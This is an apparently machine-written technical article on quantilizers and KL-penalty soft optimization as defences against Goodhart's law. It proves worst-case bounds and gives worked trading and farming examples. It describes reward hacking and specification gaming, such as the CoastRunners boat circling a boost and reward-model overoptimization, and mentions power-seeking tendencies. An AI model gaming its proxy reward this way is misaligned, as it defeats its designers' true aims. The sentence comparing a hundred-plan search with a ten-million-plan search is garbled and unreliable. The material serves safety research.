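# Quantilization and KL-Regularized Soft Optimization

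## Why maximizing a flawed measure fails, and what soft optimization is

Soft optimization is a family of methods for pursuing a goal without maximizing it. It suits cases where a designer gives an AI system a numerical goal and suspects that the goal is wrong somewhere, but cannot say where. A soft optimizer starts from behaviour that people already trust, shifts it toward higher scores, and stops short of the highest score it could reach. Two well-known methods are quantilizers and KL penalties. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of what the trusted source would do. A KL penalty, common in the training of language models, lowers the score more the further behaviour moves from a fixed reference. Some writers prefer the name "mild optimization". *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* mentions both names, then argues for the more radical course of building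 agents with no numerical goal to maximize.

### A trading agent with an incomplete goal

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presented the quantilizer in an abstract included in MIRI's announcement *New paper*. Her example is an agent that is tasked with making money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

The agent's score, here profit, is its *proxy utility*, U. The firm's owners want profit made without crashing the market, breaking the law or ruining clients, and this is the *true utility*, V. The *hidden cost*, c, is the amount by which the proxy overrates an action, so V = U − c. Nobody has written c down; if the owners could, they would have included it in U. In this example, an action is a day's trading plan. A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A *maximizer*'s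 policy is to always take the action with the highest expected U.

Suppose the firm also employs some human traders. Their habits amount to a policy too, since for any plan there is some probability that a trader would carry it out on a given day. These probabilities can serve as the *base distribution*, b, the trusted starting point for a soft optimizer. The traders vary in skill and some of their plans are poor, but they have learned many rules that U omits, so the average hidden cost of their plans is low. Trusting b means trusting only that average. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, stress that a designer can be confident about the average error over a distribution without estimating the error at any single point.

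Suppose a typical plan from the traders earns $1 million and does $10,000 of damage that doesn't appear in anyone's accounts. Suppose also that one possible sequence of orders sets off a crash and profits from it, with a U of $500 million and a c of $10 billion. The traders would almost never come up with this plan, but a maximizer with enough computing power would find it and carry it out because it has the highest U of any plan. V would then be minus $9.5 billion.

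Real systems have done the same on a small scale. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects several cases. One program, trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, ran up its score by circling endlessly over a single boost and never finished the race. Simulated creatures evolved for walking speed grew large legs and fell over, which counted as fast movement. Getting a high score on the proxy but a poor result by the designers' true aim is usually called *specification gaming* or *reward hacking*.

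### Goodhart's law

The general principle goes back to the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) credits this wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern, and notes that attempts to formalize the principle mathematically are recent.

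*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four mechanisms. In the *causal* variant, someone acts on the proxy in a way that does not bring about the goal, such as carrying an umbrella to make it rain (an example from Demski and Garrabrant). In the *adversarial* variant, another agent with its own aims manipulates the proxy. Selecting for high scores is enough by itself to produce the other two, *regressional* and *extremal* Goodhart. Soft optimization mainly targets extremal Goodhart.

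Regressional Goodhart is selection for lucky errors. Take a proxy that equals the true utility plus random noise. The options with the highest scores tend to have high true value and also favourable noise, so the winner usually turns out worse than its score. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. A basketball coach who drafts players on height alone will get a team that plays less well than its height would suggest, though height does help. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the effect for a simple case. If true utility and noise are independent, normally distributed and average zero, then

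expected V, given a score of U = U × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(noise)),

where Var is the variance, the usual measure of spread. With equal variances, an option that scores 4 is worth 2 on average and an option that scores 8 is worth 4. The buyer gets half of what the score promised, but a higher score still means a better option, and harder selection still pays.

Correcting for the noise can work better than choosing the option with the highest raw score. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a true value with a variance of 1 and a proxy that reads it either ten too high or ten too low, with even odds. If the true values centre on zero, a raw score of 9.5 almost certainly stands for a true value of −0.5, and a raw score of −8.8 for 1.2. Choosing the highest raw score ignores the half of the options that the proxy scored too low. Estimating the likeliest true value behind each score makes it possible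 to compare them all. However, these calculations often require too much computation, and they are only as good as the prior beliefs they use.

Extremal Goodhart is the more dangerous mechanism. People adopt a proxy because it tracked the goal in the cases they had seen, but strong selection pushes the choice outside that range, where the relationship may not hold. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this happens. The proxy may be a simplification whose missing terms are negligible in the familiar range and large outside it, as when a low-order curve fits a narrow band of data well but fits poorly beyond it. Or the world may work differently past some boundary, as when a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. Gao and colleagues give an example from language models. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a model that learned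 to score answers will keep giving higher scores to longer ones, even when more text no longer improves them. They had seen optimized models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

Their main experiment helps distinguish the two mechanisms. A *reward model* is a network trained on human comparisons to score responses. Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller ones on its labels, and then optimized language models against the smaller ones. As optimization continued, the large model's score rose and then fell. Normally distributed noise cannot produce the fall, because in the formula above true value keeps rising with the proxy. They therefore attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart. That attribution is an inference from the shape of the curve. The "true" utility was also itself a model's output, so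 the experiment did not test for any gap between that model and what people really want.

They also allowed for another explanation, in which extreme errors are more common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same simple setting, where the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, the harm is slight. But when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, extreme errors are common enough that, among the top-scoring options, a higher score goes with a *lower* true value. Random error alone can therefore make selection harmful, without any change in how the world works.

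More search makes extremal Goodhart worse. Suppose one plan in a million would crash the market, and any such plan outscores every ordinary one. A person who thinks up a hundred plans and takes the highest-scoring one will pick a crash plan about once in ten thousand attempts. A program that does the same with ten million plans from the same pool will avoid picking a crash plan less than once in twenty thousand attempts. The proxy is equally flawed in both cases, but the flaw rarely causes harm in the first because the search is weak.

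Demski and Garrabrant point out that a proxy may show no sign of trouble under weak optimization and then fail abruptly once optimization passes some strength. Good test results under weak optimization are therefore poor evidence that the proxy will hold up under strong optimization. A careful prior over possible errors would solve the problem in principle, but they doubt that anyone could trust such a prior to catch the faults in a proposal that a powerful search had optimized to score well under it.

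### Between imitation and maximization

A designer who doesn't know where the proxy fails can still limit how far the system moves from behaviour whose average harm is known. The quantilizer does this with one number, q, between 0 and 1. It ranks the actions in the base distribution b by proxy utility, keeps the top fraction q (measured by probability), and samples from those actions in proportion to their probabilities under b. With q = 0.1 and the traders as the base, the agent behaves like the traders on the most profitable tenth of their plans. If the traders would choose a crash plan once in a million times, the agent chooses it at most once in a hundred thousand, and its expected hidden harm is at most ten times theirs.

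Carey explains that a quantilizer imitates the base distribution b when q = 1 and, as q shrinks toward 0, approaches choosing the best-scoring action to which b gives any probability. Unlike a plain maximizer, it never chooses an action that the trusted source would never take, however small q becomes. When b gives some tiny probability to almost everything, as a language model does with text, this restriction excludes very little.

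A KL penalty also has an adjustable parameter, the weight β. A very large β keeps the system close to its reference, and a β near zero leaves it free to maximize. Describing the effect of values in between requires a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference.

### KL divergence

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two probability distributions. For each action, divide its probability under the new policy π by its probability under b. This is the *probability ratio*, the number of times likelier the action has become. Take the logarithm of each ratio, then average the logarithms, weighting each action by how often the *new* policy takes it:

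KL(π ‖ b) = Σ π(a) × ln( π(a) / b(a) ), summed over all actions a.

Suppose the traders choose a cautious plan 90% of the time and an aggressive one 10% of the time, and the new policy chooses each half the time. The aggressive plan is now 5 times as likely, and ln 5 is about 1.609. The cautious plan's ratio is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556, and its logarithm is about −0.588. Weighting each logarithm by the new policy's probability of 0.5 gives 0.805 − 0.294, a divergence of about 0.51. The divergence would be ln 10, or about 2.30, if the new policy always chose the aggressive plan, and zero if it were identical to the traders' policy.

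The divergence is measured in *nats* because it uses the natural logarithm; one nat is about 1.44 bits. If every action a policy takes is e times (about 2.72 times) as likely as it was under b, the divergence is exactly one nat.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. In the example, it is 0.37 nats when measured from the traders' side and 0.51 in the other order. The divergence is infinite if the new policy takes an action that has zero probability under b. Because it is an average, it can stay small even when one rare action has become hundreds of times more likely.

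### Where the two methods came from

Quantilizers build on the older idea of *satisficing*, which means choosing an action that meets some threshold without trying to find the best one. Satisficing falls short as a safety measure because the threshold doesn't determine which acceptable plan the agent carries out. If the threshold is a level of profit, a plan that crashes the market easily meets it. MIRI presented quantilization as a way to make satisficing precise. Its random draw from b addresses the safety problem by favouring the sort of good-enough plan that a person might have chosen.

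Taylor published the idea online in September 2015, according to the list of posts on GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* page, and followed it in January 2016 with a post that recast it as a defence against Goodhart's law. Her paper appeared at a workshop on AI, ethics and society in 2016. Carey notes that in 2017, researchers working on planning with learned models of the world independently found the same rule. Quantilizers have mostly been studied in theory, and GreaterWrong describes them as more a tool for exploring the problem than a design to build.

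KL penalties came into language-model training from a separate line of work. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) traces the objective to Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who called it "conservative fine-tuning" in 2017 and "KL-control" in 2019. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues followed Jaques in using the penalty when they trained language models on human judgements in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They used it to keep the output varied, coherent and on topic, and to stop the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model was valid. This last reason is a concern about extremal Goodhart. The same concern appears in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which introduces the penalty because a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues connected the two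 lines of work in 2022, when they cited Taylor's paper among the proposed remedies for overoptimization.

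## How a quantilizer works and what it guarantees

Taylor proved two results about quantilizers. One limits the hidden cost that a quantilizer can incur, and the other shows that no other rule achieves more proxy utility for the same worst-case cost. Both depend on the exact probabilities that the agent assigns to its actions.

### The exact definition

List the actions from the highest U to the lowest, using expected proxy utility where an action's result is uncertain. Go down the list, adding up the base probabilities. The level of U at which the running total first reaches q is the *threshold*. The quantilizer then takes each action a with probability Q(a):

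- above the threshold, Q(a) = b(a)/q;
- below the threshold, Q(a) = 0;
- at the threshold, Q(a) = (b(a)/T) × (1 − H/q), where H is the total base probability of the actions above the threshold and T is the total for the actions exactly at it.

The formula for actions at the threshold takes the probability that remains after the higher-scoring actions and divides it among the tied actions in proportion to b, as in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Carey instead puts tied actions in an arbitrary order, so that only one of them straddles the threshold.

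Suppose q = 0.1 and the traders choose plan A, which has a U of 10, 5% of the time. They choose plan B 4% of the time and plan C 6% of the time, and both have a U of 8. Every other plan scores lower. The quantilizer gives A a probability of 0.05/0.1, or 0.5. B and C share the other 0.5 in the ratio 4 to 6, so B gets 0.2 and C gets 0.3. A is now ten times as likely as it was under b, and B and C are five times as likely. If B came before C in Carey's ordering, B would get 0.4 and C 0.1. Expected proxy utility is 9 either way, and no plan becomes more than ten times as likely.

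A quantilizer sometimes has only one action to choose from. If the traders already follow their most profitable plan 30% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 always follows it, which makes the plan only about 3.3 times as likely as before.

### Sampling from the top fraction

Nobody can list every possible trading plan, so a practical program has to work from samples. It can draw n plans from b, score them all, keep the best-scoring fraction q and pick one of those at random. With n = 1,000 and q = 0.01, it picks one of the ten best-scoring plans.

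However small the sample, this shortcut never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution b. Among n draws, the expected number of copies of an action a is n × b(a). The program picks one of the qn actions it kept, so the chance that it picks a is at most n × b(a) / (qn), which is b(a)/q. If the program keeps only one action, the method becomes best-of-n.

The program can also estimate the threshold once from a large sample, then draw plans for each decision until one clears it. This takes about 1/q draws on average, or 100 at q = 0.01 and a million at q = 0.000001. With this method, an error in the estimate does weaken the protection. If a threshold meant for the top 1% of plans admits only the top 0.5%, some plans become 200 times as likely instead of 100 times.

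A designer can also train a quantilizer. Carey ranked recorded human demonstrations by proxy reward and trained networks to imitate only the best of them. The theorems apply to the exact distribution Q. Carey points out that a trained system can differ from Q because the demonstrations are only a sample from the base distribution and the network only approximates the behaviour it learns from.

### The limit on hidden cost

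The proof begins with the probability ratio, Q(a)/b(a). It equals 1/q for every action above the threshold and zero for every action below. For an action at the threshold, the definition gives

Q(a)/b(a) = (1 − H/q) / T = (q − H) / (qT).

The running total reaches q at the threshold, so H + T ≥ q, and therefore q − H ≤ T. The ratio is then at most 1/q here too, so Q(a) ≤ b(a)/q for every action a.

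The next step is to multiply both sides by the action's hidden cost, c(a), and add up over all actions:

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ b(a) × c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost. The sum on the right is the base distribution's expected hidden cost, which Carey calls k. Since V = U − c,

expected V under Q ≥ expected U under Q − k/q.

The proof holds regardless of which actions carry the cost or why the proxy overrates them. It does require c to be nonnegative, because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality. The bound applies only to a single draw, and the total cost over repeated draws can exceed it.

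For the trading firm, k is about $20,000 per plan. Ordinary damage accounts for $10,000, and a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 billion crash adds $10,000. At q = 0.1, the expected hidden cost is at most $200,000, which is small compared with a typical profit of $1 million. At q = 0.001, the limit is $20 million, so the guarantee is worthless unless the very best plans earn far more than the typical one.

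The same inequality limits the probability of any kind of behaviour. For example, let c be 1 for every plan that breaks the law and 0 for every other plan. Expected cost is then the probability of breaking the law, so the quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to break it as the traders are.

The factor 1/q is an upper bound, and the actual increase in expected hidden harm may be much smaller. With q = 0.1, expected hidden harm rises tenfold only if all of the hidden harm in the base distribution comes from the top tenth of plans ranked by U. If hidden harm is unrelated to U, its expected value doesn't rise at all. Extremal Goodhart is a reason to expect an increase closer to the bound, since the most harmful flaws are often the ones that inflate the score.

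The guarantee is also relative to b, so a poor base gives poor protection. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* considers quantilizers whose base gives equal probability to every available outcome. For most utility functions, these quantilizers, like maximizers, are more likely to choose an outcome from a larger set than from a smaller one, so quantilizing alone does not remove this tendency. A quantilizer of this kind playing Pac-Man will usually keep Pac-Man alive at first, because dying rules out most of the possible outcomes.

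### An example with a thousand plans

Suppose b gives equal probability to 1,000 plans. One of them is a trap, with a U of 100 and a hidden cost of 100, so its true value is zero. The other 999 have no hidden cost, and their U values are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The expected hidden cost under b is 100/1,000, or 0.1.

| Rule | Expected U | Expected hidden cost | Expected V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution (q = 1) | 5.1 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
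| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 7.7 | 0.2 | 7.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10.4 | 1 | 9.4 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.045 | 11.8 | 2.2 | 9.6 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 19.0 | 10 | 9.0 |
| Maximizer | 100 | 100 | 0 |

At q = 0.1, the agent picks from the trap and the 99 best ordinary plans. Those 99 plans have an average V of 9.51, and the agent picks the trap once in a hundred draws, so expected V is 0.99 × 9.51, or about 9.4. At q = 0.01, the agent picks from the trap and nine ordinary plans with an average V of 9.96. It now picks the trap once in ten draws, and expected V drops to 9.0.

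Between those two settings, expected U nearly doubles while expected V falls, so anyone who watched only the proxy would prefer the riskier setting. Demski and Garrabrant call quantilization risky because it gives designers a parameter that seems to improve performance as they adjust it, until the system fails, possibly without warning. This example leaves some room for error, since any q between 0.02 and 0.1 gives an expected V of at least 9.4.

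In every quantilizer row, the hidden cost is exactly 0.1/q, the theorem's upper bound. The trap has the highest U of any plan, so it is in the top fraction however small q is.

### Why no other rule does better

To show that a quantilizer is the best rule of its kind, Taylor considers an adversary who sees the agent's policy π and then assigns hidden costs to actions in the way that is worst for the agent. The costs can't be negative, and their expected value under the base distribution must be k.

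The adversary's best move is to put all the cost on a*, the action with the highest probability ratio, by setting c(a*) = k/b(a*). The base distribution takes this action with probability b(a*), so its expected cost is k, as required. The agent takes it with probability π(a*), so the agent's expected cost is k × π(a*)/b(a*), or k times its highest ratio. No other placement can give the agent a higher expected cost, by the same reasoning as in the proof of the limit. If the agent takes an action that has zero probability under b, the adversary can make that action arbitrarily costly without raising the base distribution's expected cost, so the agent's possible loss has no limit.

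A policy's worst-case cost therefore depends only on its highest probability ratio. If the designers cap that ratio at 1/q, no action a can have a probability above b(a)/q. To maximize expected proxy utility U under this cap, the agent gives the highest-scoring action its maximum probability, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. This policy is the q-quantilizer. Any policy with a lower expected U must give some probability to a lower-scoring action while a higher-scoring one is below its cap, so shifting probability to the higher-scoring action would increase expected U.

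A simple alternative to the quantilizer is a mixture that imitates the base distribution 90% of the time and maximizes U the other 10%. In the thousand-plan example, the mixture chooses the trap with probability 0.1009, about 101 times the base probability, so its worst-case cost is almost the same as that of a quantilizer with q = 0.01. But its expected U is only 14.6, against the quantilizer's 19.0, and its expected V is 4.5, against 9.0. The mixture puts nearly all the risk it is allowed on one plan, and the rest of the time it chooses average plans when it could be choosing good ones.

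Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, treats quantilization as a constrained maximization. The agent maximizes expected U, subject to a ceiling on its expected hidden cost. It must respect the ceiling for *every* non-negative c whose average under b is at most k. Alternatively, the designers can set no ceiling and have the agent maximize the value it is sure to get:

expected U under π − k × (highest value of π(a)/b(a)).

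In this version, the agent and the adversary play a zero-sum game, and the quantilizer's policy is the agent's equilibrium strategy. Solving the game determines q, so the designers don't have to choose it in advance. With k = 0.1 in the thousand-plan example, the guaranteed value peaks at about 9.6, when q is about 0.045. The designers could calculate this q from U, b and k alone, without knowing which plan is the trap.

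But they would need a good estimate of k. If they estimated it at 0.08 instead of 0.1, the formula would give a guarantee of 20 for always choosing the plan with a U of 100, and a lower one at any larger q. They would therefore choose that plan, the trap, every time and get nothing. Demski and Garrabrant ask how anyone would estimate the expected error in practice, and the theorems give no method.

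The essay *infrafunctions and robust optimization*, which credits Taylor and Kosoy with the original result, describes the state of belief that makes quantilizing the best response. The agent believes only that the average size of the gap between U and V is small under the base distribution. The proxy U may therefore underrate some actions as well as overrate others, but this doesn't change the best policy, because an adversary choosing V gains nothing by making an action better than it looks. A limit on the average *squared* gap would instead lead to a rule that favours actions more the further their U exceeds a threshold.

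### Why the choice has to be random

A more obvious way to combine a proxy with trusted behaviour is to add a bonus for actions that the trusted source is likely to take. The agent would choose the action with the highest value of

U(a) + λ × ln b(a),

where λ sets the size of the bonus. In the thousand-plan example this changes nothing. All the plans are equally likely, so they all get the same bonus, and the agent chooses the trap.

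The bonus can help when the trap is rarer than the other plans, but it still doesn't give the agent a 1/q limit on its hidden cost. Suppose b gives the trap a probability of one in a million and each ordinary plan a probability of about one in a thousand. The trap scores 90 points of U higher than the best ordinary plan, and its ln b is about 6.9 lower, so any λ above roughly 13 rules the trap out. The agent then chooses the ordinary plan with a U of 10 every time, which makes that plan about a thousand times as likely as it was under b. If that plan has a hidden cost the designers didn't foresee, the agent incurs it on every run.

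Making λ larger doesn't solve the problem. The expected score of a random choice is an average of its options' scores, so it can't be higher than the best option's score. *infrafunctions and robust optimization* gives the general result that a mixture of options is optimal for a utility function only if every option in the mixture is optimal. Any agent that maximizes a fixed score for each action can therefore do as well by always taking a single action, and usually only one action is best.

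If an algorithm always takes the same action a, that action's probability ratio is 1/b(a), which grows as the base distribution spreads over more options. With a million equally likely plans, the ratio is a million. If a plan can include an order of any size at any moment, each exact plan may have zero probability under b, in which case the worst-case loss has no limit. Carey draws this conclusion about every algorithm that picks one action by a weighted sum of optimization and imitation. All the published methods for combining reinforcement learning with demonstrations that Carey knew of in 2019 were variations on such a sum, and none was designed to handle errors in the reward.

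A KL penalty resembles the bonus, but it can make a random policy score higher than every fixed choice. Subtracting β × KL(π ‖ b) from expected U gives the agent a bonus of β × ln b(a) for each action, plus β times the *entropy* of its policy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. The entropy term can favor a random policy because it depends on the whole policy, not on any one action. The quantilizer's highest probability ratio also depends on the whole policy, and penalizing it has the same effect.

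The case for randomizing depends on planning for the worst. If the designers could put trustworthy probabilities on the possible hidden costs, they could subtract each plan's expected cost from its U and take the plan with the highest result. In the thousand-plan example, someone who saw one plan scoring ten times as high as any other might suspect an error and choose the best ordinary plan, whose true value of 10 is more than any quantilizer achieves. A quantilizer makes no such inference from the scores, but it needs only an average cost under b, not a trustworthy prior over the proxy's errors.

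## Checking whether the guarantee fits the task

The proof of the 1/q bound assumes that hidden cost is never negative, but real proxies can underrate actions as well as overrate them. For example, a trading plan's profit leaves out any benefit or harm to other people. Carey worked out which rule gives the best guarantee when the proxy can err in either direction, and that rule isn't always a quantilizer.

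### The robust reward problem

In what Carey calls a *robust reward problem*, the agent has a set of possible actions, an explicit reward (the proxy U) and human demonstrations, which supply the base distribution b. Its true performance is V = U + I, where I is an *implicit reward* that the agent never observes. I is the hidden cost with its sign reversed, so a plan that does $10,000 of unrecorded harm has an implicit reward of −$10,000. I can also be positive, when a plan does unrecorded good.

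If the implicit reward I could take any values, no rule could guarantee anything. Carey therefore assumes that the average implicit reward of the demonstrated actions is at least −k, reasoning that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but must then show it in practice. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected V in the worst case this condition allows. That policy depends on what else the designers know about I.

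| What the designers know about I | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed expected V |
|---|---|---|
| Never above m | Quantilizer | expected U under Q − k/q − m(1 − q)/q |
| Never below −L | Maximizer or imitator | the larger of (highest U − L) and (expected U under b − k) |
| No limit either way | Imitator | expected U under b − k |

### A ceiling on hidden benefit

Taylor's original theorem covers m = 0, and Carey's extension changes the proof only slightly. The quantity m − I can't be negative, and its average under b is at most m + k. By the 1/q bound, its average under the quantilizer is at most (m + k)/q, and rearranging gives the formula in the table.

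Unseen benefits can greatly weaken the guarantee. If the trading firm's plans can each do up to $100,000 of unrecorded good, the limit on expected hidden loss at q = 0.1 rises from $200,000 to $1.1 million. In the worst case, the quantilizer keeps the tenth of plans that each do $1.1 million of harm and discards the rest, which each do $100,000 of good. The average loss under b is still only $20,000, because the benefits offset most of the harm. Designers can avoid this problem by limiting the average *harm* under b and giving no credit for benefits. The k/q bound then holds however large the benefits are.

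Carey's example of a task with a ceiling is the game Video Pinball. A player can nudge the table so that the ball bounces between two bumpers indefinitely, running up the score. Suppose the designers want high scores without this trick. U is the game score, and the implicit reward I is a penalty proportional to the share of time the ball spends between the bumpers. A player who never uses the trick gets an implicit reward of zero, which is the highest possible, so m = 0.

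Even with a ceiling, quantilizing has a better guarantee than imitation only if it raises expected U by more than (k + m)(1 − q)/q. For the traders at q = 0.1 and m = 0, the increase must exceed $180,000 per plan. If all plans score about the same, imitation is the better choice.

### A floor under hidden loss

Now suppose that hidden harm can't exceed L but hidden benefit has no limit. A farm might use an agent to choose what to plant on a test plot, scoring each choice by its revenue. The worst hidden harm is ruined soil, which the farm can replace for $2,000. A hidden benefit, such as a discovery that helps every other field, could be worth any amount.

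Suppose the farmers' usual choices bring in $3,000 on average and k = $500. The top tenth of choices bring in $7,000 on average, and the best one brings in $9,000. Maximizing guarantees $7,000, quantilizing with q = 0.1 guarantees $5,000, and imitation guarantees $2,500. If new soil costs $8,000 instead, imitation still guarantees $2,500, but maximizing guarantees only $1,000 and quantilizing could lose $1,000.

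The quantilizer does badly because it discards actions. An adversary can assign the full hidden loss, L, to every action the quantilizer keeps, and enough benefit to a discarded action to hold the average under b at −k. The maximizer also incurs the full loss, but it gets a higher U. The imitator takes every action as often as the demonstrators did, so it gets the benefit as well as the loss. A mixture of imitation and maximization has a guarantee between theirs. Carey's theorem states that no rule can beat *either* guarantee, but the proof shows only that no rule can beat the higher of the two.

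A floor on what a proxy leaves out can also limit the harm from maximizing that proxy. In an example from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), true utility is happiness plus beauty, but the proxy counts only happiness. Because resources are scarce, maximizing the proxy drives beauty down to its minimum of zero and happiness up to about 4.25. True utility is then about 4.25, which is up from 4 if the world started with 2 of each but down from 6 if it started with 3 of each. With a lower minimum for beauty, both outcomes would be worse.

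### No limit either way

Without a ceiling or a floor, only exact imitation has any guarantee. A policy that differs from b must take some action more often than the demonstrators did and another less often. Suppose the traders choose each of two plans half the time, and the agent chooses the first 51% of the time. An adversary can give the first plan a hidden loss of $1 billion and the second a hidden benefit of $1 billion. The traders then break even on average, while the agent loses an average of $20 million. The adversary can make the agent's average loss arbitrarily large by raising the $1 billion figure.

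Carey puts two simulated control tasks in this class. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should travel far without falling, but its explicit reward is the average forward lean at its ankle. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach the finish quickly, but its explicit reward is how far right it is at each step. A quantilizer may still do well on a task without a guarantee, as one of Carey's did when it beat imitation at Hopper.

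### What the score and the demonstrations leave out

To check whether the quantilizer's guarantee applies, designers can list everything that matters in the task and confirm that either the score or the demonstrations cover each item. At the trading firm, the score covers profit but not avoiding crashes, which the demonstrations cover because the traders avoid them. If the traders often misuse confidential information and the score doesn't penalize it, neither covers that harm. This makes k large from the start, and the quantilizer may multiply the harm by up to 1/q. In *When to use quantilization*, a 2019 post, Carey argues that teachers may forget to list some failures, but shouldn't leave out the ones they often commit themselves.

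The demonstrations must also stay as good as they were when the designers judged them. An example from the discussion under Carey's post is a school that hires at random from teachers whose pupils' test scores are above some threshold. This works well if the scores in the pool overstate learning by a fixed, limited amount. But once teachers know the rule, they may all teach to the test as hard as they can, and then nothing limits the gap between scores and learning.

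Rare, very good side effects are harder to check. Suppose one ordinary trading plan in a million does $10 billion of good through a long chain of consequences, and another does $10 billion of harm. Under b, the two cancel out. If the harmful plan is in the top tenth by profit and the beneficial one isn't, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected hidden loss of $100,000 per plan and none of the offsetting benefit. Carey credits Taylor with raising this concern, under the name "butterfly effects", and makes it a condition of quantilizing that the AI doesn't make large unseen benefits rarer. The designers couldn't check this condition from their records, because a few thousand demonstrations would almost certainly contain no such plan.

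Carey thinks a fully general, autonomous agent belongs in the class with no limits, because its actions could have enormous distant effects of either kind. For narrower tasks, he left open whether a ceiling of zero is realistic. Performing modestly better than people must also be enough for the task.

### How hidden cost rises with the score

A valid guarantee can still be too weak to help. A quantilizer's performance depends on how fast hidden cost grows as U rises.

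Suppose 90% of the traders' plans earn $1 million and 9.9% earn $3 million, all with negligible hidden harm. The other 0.1% earn $10 million by rigging prices and do $50 million of hidden harm. Imitation has an expected V of about $1.16 million. With q = 0.5, this rises only to $1.31 million, because most of the plans the agent keeps earn only $1 million. With q = 0.1, it is $2.57 million. With q = 0.001, the agent keeps only the price-rigging plans, and expected V is minus $40 million.

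Now suppose the $3 million plans do $5 million of hidden harm each. Every plan that scores above the ordinary level is now bad, so any q below 1 gives a worse result than imitation. The designers need a better proxy rather than a different value of q.

An alternative rule is to pick at random among plans that score within, say, 10% of the maximum. This avoids mediocre plans, but it is more likely to leave only harmful ones, as in the example above, where only price-rigging would remain.

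Designers can also set up the task so that a safe plan scores close to the maximum. Suppose an agent has steel and simple tools, and its score stops rising once it has made one paperclip. People can think of a safe way to make the paperclip, and there are probably many similar plans, so a quantilizer has a good chance of choosing one. This relies on people being right that the plan is safe.

### Discarding the very top

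In the trading example, the worst plans have the highest scores. Alex Altair asked in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* (2023) why an agent shouldn't discard the top plans and sample only between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or simply take the action at the 99th percentile. Sampling from that band would work well here because it contains only harmless $3 million plans.

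Discarding the top plans works in this example because the example specifies where the harm is. Taylor's rule assumes only a limit on average hidden cost, which could fall on any plan. An adversary who knows the agent's policy will put the cost inside the remaining band. The agent is about 11 times as likely as b to choose each plan in that band, compared with 10 times if it sampled from the whole top tenth. Discarding the top therefore raises the worst-case cost and lowers expected U.

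If designers know that the proxy becomes less reliable near the top, discarding it can be right. Jeremy Gillen derived a rule for this situation in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023). His agent has a range of estimates for each policy π instead of a single score. It assigns a probability density, φ(v | π), to each possible true value v between 0 and 1. The designers test these estimates on policies drawn from b and obtain a limit, B, on the average "surprise":

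average of −ln φ(V(π) | π) under b ≤ B.

Surprise is high when the true value is one the agent considered unlikely. Gillen adds a constant, C, to surprise so that it can't be negative, and treats the sum as a hidden cost. By the usual argument, the average of this cost under a new policy distribution is at most (B + C)/q, where 1/q is now that distribution's highest probability ratio. The agent considers every utility function that satisfies this limit and chooses the distribution with the best worst case.

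If the agent is very unsure about a policy, an adversary can assign it a low true value without causing much surprise. A top-scoring policy with a very noisy estimate can therefore have a lower worst-case value than a policy with a modest but reliable score, and Gillen's rule may leave out the top-scoring one. In other cases the rule is exactly a quantilizer and keeps the top-scoring policies.

The limit B may be far above the actual average loss. In his toy examples, Gillen used an invented limit more than ten times the actual average loss. He based this gap on a theoretical bound of about 16% on the error of a handwritten-digit classifier whose true error was estimated at 1.8%.

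Another reply to Altair points out that discarding the top-scoring options suits tasks like stacking blocks, where 99th-percentile performance is good enough. It doesn't suit curing cancer, because people almost never produce a plan that would succeed.

### Other assumptions about the error

A commenter on Gillen's post observes that almost every method of restraining an optimizer is the best response to *some* worst-case problem. Designers have to decide which problem resembles theirs. Researchers in reward-robust reinforcement learning make this choice explicit by specifying a set of plausible rewards and training the agent to maximize its worst-case performance across the set. According to *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), existing methods typically define the set by how far its rewards diverge, on average, from a base reward.

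Designers might instead know roughly how many states give a false reward. Tom Everitt and colleagues analyzed this case in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, at most 10 states report a false reward, and 200 states report at least 0.9. An agent that picks one of the 200 at random and stays there has an expected true reward of at least 0.9 × 190/200, or 0.855. A maximizer might settle in a state that reports a false reward and get no true reward. The result is weaker when the agent can't stay in one state and must spend much of its time travelling between high-reward states.

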